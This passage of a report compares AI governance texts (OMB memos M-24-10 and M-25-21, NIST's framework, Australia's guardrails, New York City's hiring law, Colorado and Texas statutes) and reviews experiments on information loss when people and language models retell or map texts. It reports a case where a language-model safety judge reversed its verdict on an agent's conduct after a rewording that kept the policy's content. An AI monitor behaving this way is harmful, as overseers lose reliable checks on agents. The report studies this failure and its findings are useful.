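| Who must act | Agencies; only the chief AI officer can exempt a use presumed to be covered | Agencies; another official can exempt such a use by notifying the chief AI officer in writing | Partly replaced |
| Under what conditions | A fail-safe when nobody can step in | A fail-safe when practicable | Replaced |
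| What must be done or be possible | Test, oversee, notify, hear appeals, offer an opt-out | Test, oversee, hear appeals | Narrowed, though more systems need appeals |
| How it is shown | Realistic tests, yearly reviews, a public inventory | Tests, periodic reviews, a public inventory, a signature from whoever accepts the risk | Partly narrowed, with the signature added |

Most of the structure survived. Agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of their AI and stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the minimum practices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes this point in its title, and Friedler and Selbst also find the continuity more striking than the changes. Continuity is a fair description of how agencies govern AI, but a less accurate one of what an affected person can expect to be told.

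### Which changes were deliberate?

M-25-21 drops the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler and Selbst read this as a policy choice, since the administration had also revoked executive orders on equity. They also read the removal of notice and opt-outs as a deliberate shift away from individual redress. Other cuts are harder to interpret because the memo is about a third shorter than M-24-10 (roughly 9,700 words against 14,700), and an editor may have cut detail to save words without meaning to change a duty.

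The change to the fail-safe rule may have been unintentional. M-24-10 had a footnote explaining that a safety mechanism might need to act too quickly for a human to approve it. OMB kept the footnote in 2025 but attached it to a sentence that no longer mentions situations where human intervention is impracticable. An editor who meant to change the rule would probably have removed or rewritten the footnote. Agencies have to follow the new wording whether or not the change was intended.

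Moving a phrase can also strengthen a text. Under M-24-10, agencies had to watch for discrimination arising from "unforeseen circumstances". M-25-21 drops discrimination from that provision and requires monitoring for unforeseen circumstances in general. This is a little closer to NIST's condition about limiting harm in unexpected settings, although detecting a problem isn't the same as limiting it.

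### What agencies did with the memos

Compliance was uneven from the start. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found that only about half of agencies published their plans under M-24-10 by the deadline. Friedler and Selbst compare two inventories from the same period. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 uses that affected rights or safety and obtained extensions for almost all of them, but assessed the rest thoroughly. It recorded, for example, that clinicians might rely too heavily on the score from a suicide-risk model and that the model's performance was declining. The Department of Justice reported 140 such uses and took no extensions. It entered "None" under key risks for every working system it had to assess, including a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

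Agencies also differed under M-25-21, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as a "more flexible, agency-driven model". The National Archives (NARA, 2025) planned for a team led by its chief AI officer to review every use, and its safeguards for generative AI included human review of all outputs. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reports that agencies' plans vary widely in how they approach high-impact uses. According to FedScoop, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in their inventories. They may have had none or read the definition narrowly.

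That classification also affects what the public can find out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without describing each one, but requires them to report every high-impact use individually.

Later texts narrowed the rules further without amending M-25-21. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it is the principal basis for decisions on federal employment, including "pre-employment screening". In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that supports evaluating applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are compatible if "supporting" an evaluation stops short of being its principal basis. But a manager with a ranked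 list of 800 applications may look only at the top 20, and the ranking would then determine the outcome for the other 780.

A new Department of Homeland Security directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). OMB allows waivers of its minimum practices only for a specific application, after a written risk assessment.

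A lack of money can also undo a requirement that the text preserves, which a reader could not have predicted by comparing the two memos. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

### The ordered revision of NIST's framework

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends that NIST revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

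NIST has since published other AI documents, including the concept note for critical infrastructure, but in mid-2026 Dhiman still described the revision of the framework as ongoing. Without revised wording to compare with the earlier text, any conclusion about the five elements has to be conditional.

The government announced the instruction, dated it and named the subjects to remove. People can argue about it openly, so it isn't drift. Drift could still occur when NIST carries it out, because GOVERN 3.2, which covers human oversight roles, is in the framework's diversity category.

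| Possible edit | Effect on diversity | Effect on GOVERN 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the category heading and the outcome on diverse teams | Removed, as ordered | All five elements kept |
| Delete the whole category | Removed, as ordered | All five elements dropped |
| Delete the category and move the outcome elsewhere | Removed, as ordered | Wording kept, but crosswalks that cite its number now fail |

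The second edit would also remove the outcome on which the bank framework bases its objective for supervising how people and AI work together. NIST may be able to avoid this, since OMB removed equity language from M-25-21 but kept a separate practice on human oversight. However, OMB also changed the fail-safe condition in the same round of editing, which is a reason for caution.

The Generative AI Profile could be harder to revise. One of the twelve risks it lists is information integrity, which includes large-scale misinformation campaigns. NIST could delete the word "misinformation" and still ask developers to record where synthetic content came from. If NIST deleted the whole risk, people who see a faked video would lose part of the transparency the profile added for them.

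### Australia's ten guardrails and six practices

In September 2024 the Australian government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, with ten guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI. In October 2025 its National AI Centre condensed them into six practices in the Guidance for AI Adoption, which is also voluntary. Several guardrails no longer have their own heading, so readers need the crosswalk the government published between the two texts.

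| Guardrails (2024) | Nearest practice by title (2025) |
|---|---|
| Enable human control or intervention, to achieve meaningful human oversight | Maintain human control |
| Inform end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions and content | Share essential information |
| Be transparent with other organisations in the supply chain | Share essential information |
| Let people affected by AI challenge its use or outcomes | None |
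| Keep records so that third parties can assess compliance | None |
| Test AI systems and monitor them once deployed | Test and monitor |

The other three practices are deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts and planning accordingly, and measuring and managing risks. A process for challenging decisions could fit under the practice on impacts, and record-keeping could fit under several. The missing headings therefore show that the government merged these guardrails rather than abandoning them.

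Headings still matter because a busy organisation may copy them without the detailed guidance. The verdicts below apply to a company that adopted only the six headings as its AI policy.

| Element | Ten guardrails | Six titles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | End-users and people affected | Nobody named | Dropped |
| Who must act | The organisation | The organisation | Kept |
| Under what conditions | AI-enabled decisions, interactions and content | Whenever information is "essential" | Replaced |
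| What must be done or be possible | Intervene, inform, hear challenges | Keep control, share information | Narrowed |
| How it is shown | Tests, and records open to third parties | Tests and monitoring | Narrowed |

A recruitment firm with this policy could send technical information to its clients, keep a manager in control of the system and give rejected applicants no way to contest a result. That is much less likely under the full guidance. But condensing the text probably brought in small businesses that would never have worked through ten guardrails, and if they follow the short policy, it may protect applicants better than longer guidance they would have ignored.

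### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Employers must obtain an independent bias audit within the year before they use such a tool, publish a summary, and notify candidates who live in the city. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, after its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote a rule to implement it.

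The law covers tools whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rule limits that phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the output counts for more than any other criterion;
- the output overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%. The score could easily decide which of two candidates gets the job. In ordinary English it substantially assists the decision, but the rule requires neither an audit nor a notice because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

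| Element | Statute | Implementing rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Candidates and employees assessed by a covered tool | The same group, but with fewer tools covered | Narrowed in effect |
| Who must act | Employers and employment agencies | The same | Kept |
| Under what conditions | The tool substantially assists or replaces a decision | The tool is the sole, heaviest or overruling factor | Narrowed |
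| What must be done or be possible | Bias audit and notice | The same, with audit calculations specified | Kept, in more detail |
| How it is shown | A published audit summary | The same, with required contents | Kept, in more detail |

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, which means they found audits for at most 5% of the employers.

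The counts don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use an automated tool, might use one the rule doesn't cover, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered and don't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" for this reason.

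An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that the definition is only part of the explanation. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's helpline also misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. A broader definition would not have fixed the helpline or made the department's reviews more thorough.

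The definition made weak enforcement harder to detect. If employers had been required to publish a short statement that they use no covered tool, including the weight they give to any AI score, the students could have distinguished employers outside the rule from those that had simply published nothing. M-25-21 places a similar requirement on federal agencies, which must publish summaries when they decide that a use on OMB's list isn't actually high-impact.

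### When a statute rewards following a framework

NIST wrote its framework for voluntary use, so a vague sentence in it might cause little more than disagreement among an organisation's managers. Vague wording matters more once a legislature offers a legal defence to companies that follow the framework, because a court may then have to decide what following it means.

Under Colorado's original AI Act, since repealed and replaced, a company could claim a defence to a violation only if it had discovered and corrected the violation itself and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The Act named the "latest version" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and also allowed equivalent frameworks.

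The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, also protects some companies that discover their own violations. One way to qualify is to find the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework. The NIST document named in the Act is the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, not the AI Risk Management Framework on which NIST based it.

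| Law | NIST text named | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's original Act | AI Risk Management Framework | Latest version |
| Texas Act | Generative AI Profile | Most recent version |

The profile Texas chose is a poor fit for many companies. A bank's credit-scoring model doesn't generate text or images, so much of the profile doesn't apply to it. The profile also has no actions for MAP 3.5, so a company that relied on it alone could seek the defence without assessing its human oversight processes. Texas also accepts other recognised frameworks, so a company can choose one that fits its system better, or a weaker one that makes the defence easier to obtain.

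Both states referred to whichever edition is current, so legislators do not have to amend the law each time NIST improves its text. A stronger rule on robustness or oversight would automatically apply to the defence, and so would a deletion. If NIST removed the information integrity risk from the profile to carry out the White House's instruction, a Texas company could qualify for the defence without considering that risk, and the Texas legislature would not have voted on the change. Naming the July 2024 edition would prevent that, but companies would then still be protected for following the old text after NIST had corrected it. A legislature could avoid both problems by naming a dated edition and having a state agency review each new one before it takes effect.

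## Experiments on what is lost when texts are retold or mapped

Comparing two versions of a framework shows what changed, but each real chain of adaptations happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether a loss is typical or due to chance. Researchers can address this by running many transmission chains from the same starting text. In each chain, one person's account becomes the next person's source. The researchers list the facts in the messages and count how many remain after each step.

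### People retelling a message

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed risks, changed as people passed it on. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain had three minutes to read each of six media articles, then discussed the chemical with the second person without the articles. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. From recordings of the conversations, the researchers identified 61 units of information, such as a suspected link to cancer in mice.

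In one chain, presented as typical, the first person mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new units, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, the risk that a unit would disappear was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per step. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's message were absent from another's at the start, and 87% were absent by the tenth position.

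The kind of information made no significant difference to whether it survived, but reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. Participants who saw the chemical as riskier tended to play up its dangers and leave out reassurance, though the correlation was weak (0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants rated the risk after their conversations, so the conversations may also have shaped the ratings.

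In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) came closer to how people adapt documents, because their participants wrote messages instead of talking. They ran 14 chains of eight positions, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, and split each chain in two at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person received the original articles along with the fifth person's message; in the other, only the message.

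Rereading the originals cut the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20% but did not restore the original balance. On nuclear energy, the sixth person's message was more negative than the first person's in both branches, and the branches did not differ significantly. That comparison included only seven chains, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, the result suggests that an author who reopens the source may restate it more accurately but still choose from it much as earlier authors did.

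### Language models rewriting text

Language models make much longer chains practical. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated the chain 100 times. At each step they told the model to share "the important parts" with the next one. Of the 26 facts and phrases they tracked, about nine survived on average (34%). Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off. By the end, the article had shrunk to about 50 words.

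The rewrites always kept the name of the city, but about half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after a single rewrite. In a related study, a text began with three viewpoints on data privacy and ended with fewer than one, on average. Readers found the final texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

The instruction encouraged the model to shorten the text, so 34% is not a general survival rate. The order in which parts of the text were lost is more relevant to AI frameworks, where a protection can depend on a qualifier. For example, "A nurse can stop the pump at any time" still reads like a complete rule without "at any time".

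Translation can change facts even when models are told to preserve the full meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle. After 100 rounds through Thai, it described a small car that received compensation after a rock caused an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage.

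Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, the share of individual claims in the new text that the original supports. In chains that mixed French, Thai and two models, the score fell to about 6% after ten rounds. However, FActScore is poor at detecting omissions. A policy that left out the nurse's stop button could score 100% if its remaining claims were accurate.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of word choice, reduced the damage. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details also helped.

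A text can stop changing and still be inaccurate. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the likeliest next word, it usually settled quickly on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. With some randomness, it kept producing new versions for longer. One model changed "We begin with a prologue" to "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and a near-copy without ever restoring "we". In a rule, that change would remove the party who must act, and every later version would look stable.

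Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested tasks closer to office work, using real documents from 52 fields. They gave 19 models pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again, so any difference from the original counted as an error. After 20 edits, the three leading models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly corrupted it. Readers may find corruption harder to spot, since nothing is visibly missing.

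Longer documents and irrelevant files made the results worse, and basic tools for editing files and running code didn't help. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least ten points out of 100 in one pair of edits. These rates will soon be out of date. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 points in 16 months, and later models may do better. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says the research aimed to develop ways to evaluate long tasks, so the 25% figure is not a forecast for an ordinary editing job.

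### Measuring agreement about a mapping

A crosswalk can go wrong even when no text is rewritten, because the mapper may misjudge whether two provisions correspond. One way to test such judgements is to have two experts label the same pairs separately.

The percentage of topics on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. NIST's comparison with Japan's guidelines marks 33 of 39 topics "No differences noted". Two reviewers who each gave that label to 33 randomly chosen topics would still agree on about 74% of the 39. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two real reviewers agreed on 80% of the topics, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

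Jagiello and Hills used another statistic, Cronbach's alpha, to check their own coding. The experimenter counted the positive and negative statements in all 154 messages, and five helpers who didn't know the purpose of the study produced a second set of counts. Alpha was 0.96 for negative statements and 0.97 for positive ones, close to the maximum of 1. The two sets of counts therefore rose and fell together, though the coders may not have picked out the same statements. Recognising a negative statement is also easier than deciding whether two clauses impose the same duty.

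People seem to be more cautious when judging legal meaning. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators compared legal sentences with simplified versions. Most were reluctant to call any pair equivalent, so the researchers made the rating scale less assertive. A mapper who labels two AI provisions "equal" makes the kind of judgement these annotators were reluctant to make.

Dhiman points to UGAF-ITS, a framework that uses a reproducible method to combine the three anchor texts into twelve controls for intelligent transport systems. Other people can repeat the method's steps, but finding out whether independent experts would choose the same pairs would require asking them.

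Language models can propose mappings quickly, but they make errors. *PolicyKG* (2026), a system for turning institutional policies into rules a computer can check, addresses three failures of simple prompting: the model invents terms, blurs the difference between what is required, allowed and forbidden, and words the same rule differently from one run to the next. PolicyKG therefore labels each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or not a rule before converting it, so that a reviewer can check the label.

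The table combines these failures with the error types in *JUDGEBERT*. The examples are invented.

| Error | Example in an AI policy |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Stop the system at any time" becomes "stop the system" |
| Inconsistent terms | "Deployer" becomes "user" in some clauses but not others |
| Confusion | A duty to inform applicants becomes a duty to inform auditors |
| Lost difference between duty and permission | "May include a backup" becomes "must include a backup" |
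| Invented term | A rule refers to a "safety score" that the organisation doesn't have |
| Unstable wording | Two runs give the same rule different names |

People make some of these errors too, as in the paper that called the AI Act's optional fallback mechanisms mandatory.

In *AspisAI* (2026), a language model suggests links between standards, and a program with fixed rules accepts or rejects them. Repeated runs show whether the same links survive each time. Links that survive every run can still be wrong, because a faulty rule would accept the same wrong link each time. The demonstration used a simulated energy company, so it cannot show how often the method would mismatch real clauses, such as Article 14 of the AI Act and NIST's MAP 3.5.

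Using a model to score mappings or rewritten policies is also risky. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an AI agent's conduct against a written policy. The model returned "safe" on all three runs, and again after the researchers put the policy into the passive voice. After another rewording that kept the same content, it returned "unsafe". A judge like this could report a change in meaning where only the wording had changed, though a single case doesn't establish an error rate.

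### A simple model of retention

If each adaptation keeps 90% of the elements in its source, and losing one element doesn't affect the others, the expected share left after n adaptations is 0.9ⁿ, or 66% after four. If each adaptation keeps 80%, which is close to the later rate among Moussaïd and colleagues' participants, the expected share after four is 41%.

The result changes considerably if whoever compares a draft with the original restores half of the missing elements.

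| How the authors produce the fourth version | Each step keeps 90% | Each step keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|
| From the previous version, with no checks | 66% | 41% |
| The same, with one check after the fourth step | 83% | 70% |
| The same, with a check after every step | 91% | 84% |
| Directly from the original | 90% | 80% |

With a check after every step, the losses and repairs soon balance. Suppose a share x of the original is present before a step that keeps 90% of it, and the check then restores half of what is missing. The share afterwards is 0.5 + 0.45x. Repeating this brings x to about 91%, where it stays however long the chain becomes. Working directly from the original does nearly as well, but a company that skipped the sector profile would also lose any useful material the profile had added.

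*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a study of how language models learn from one another, followed successive generations of simple models trained on books by Darwin and Melville. Rare words disappeared through chance sampling, at close to the predicted rate, and fresh original text replaced them. If policy texts behave similarly, a protection that appears once in a framework is more likely to disappear than one repeated in every chapter.

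The assumption of independence is doubtful, partly because some elements are more durable than others. Suppose half the elements always survive and each of the rest has an 80% chance of surviving each step. The first step still loses 10% on average, but 51% of the elements remain after 20 steps, compared with 12% in the simple model. Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after two edits and 71.5 after 20, whereas a constant rate of loss would have left it at about 56.

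Elements also tend to disappear together. If each element of a requirement that has all five, from who is protected to how compliance is shown, has an independent 90% chance of surviving a step, the chance that all five survive four steps is 12%. If authors always keep or cut the whole sentence, that chance rises to 66%, even though the average loss per element is the same. Deleting NIST's category on workforce diversity, for example, would remove every element of its outcome on oversight roles.

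*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), a study of AI agents that hand work to one another, raises the further objection that this kind of formula treats any error as total failure, although one wrong fact in a long document usually doesn't ruin a task. That is fair for most office work, but safety-critical content is different, because a drug pump that nobody can stop is dangerous even if the policy covering it is otherwise complete.

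### Are framework authors like the participants?

No published experiment appears to have passed an AI framework along a chain of authors. The studies above make some kinds of loss more plausible, but their percentages don't apply to AI frameworks.

Unlike someone recalling an article from memory, framework authors can keep the source open, take months over a draft and correct one another in committee. Public comment brings in people who may notice what the committee missed. These safeguards should greatly reduce accidental distortion, and Jagiello and Hills' finding on rereading supports that.

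Drafting committees are less likely to prevent losses that suit their members than to notice errors. A committee of bankers may catch a misquoted definition and still agree that a right of appeal is too expensive. In a computer simulation by Moussaïd and colleagues, a neutral message soon came to express worry as it passed along a chain of people who were all worried about a risk. Outside comments could counteract a shared bias like this, if the people who would lose a protection hear about the draft in time.

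Page limits work much like the instruction to pass on the important parts. The White House's 2025 memo on federal AI use is about a third shorter than the one it replaced, and its editors had to decide what was important. A document's structure also affects what is lost, though these experiments did not test this. For example, the bank framework's matrix has no place for NIST's unnumbered condition about limiting harm, although its authors worked closely from NIST's text.

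### An experiment on AI frameworks

A direct test could start with several clauses from the anchor texts on robustness, transparency and human oversight. A panel would first divide each clause into the five elements and mark the safety-critical ones. Compliance officers, engineers and lawyers would then form chains of four. The first person in each chain would write a sector profile, the second a list of controls, the third a company policy and the fourth a page of instructions for staff.

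In some chains, each author would see only the previous version, while in others they would also have the original. Further groups could test page limits, committees of three in place of single authors, and a round of public comment. To test how interests affect the text, the researchers could tell some authors that they represent the vendor and others that they represent patients or loan applicants. Language models could run through the same chains cheaply, but they couldn't replace the human groups.

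Two coders who didn't know which group a text came from would judge each element as kept, narrowed, widened, replaced or dropped, and the researchers would report the coders' agreement as kappa. The number of chains matters more than the number of clauses because everything in a chain passes through the same four people. Suppose a protection survived in 66% of chains without the original and 91% of chains with it. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 40 chains in each group, or 320 participants for that comparison alone.

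To tell a harmful loss from a sensible specialisation, reviewers would need to go beyond counting elements and check whether each final policy allows test systems that the original clause would have ruled out, such as the loan software whose refusals nobody can reverse.
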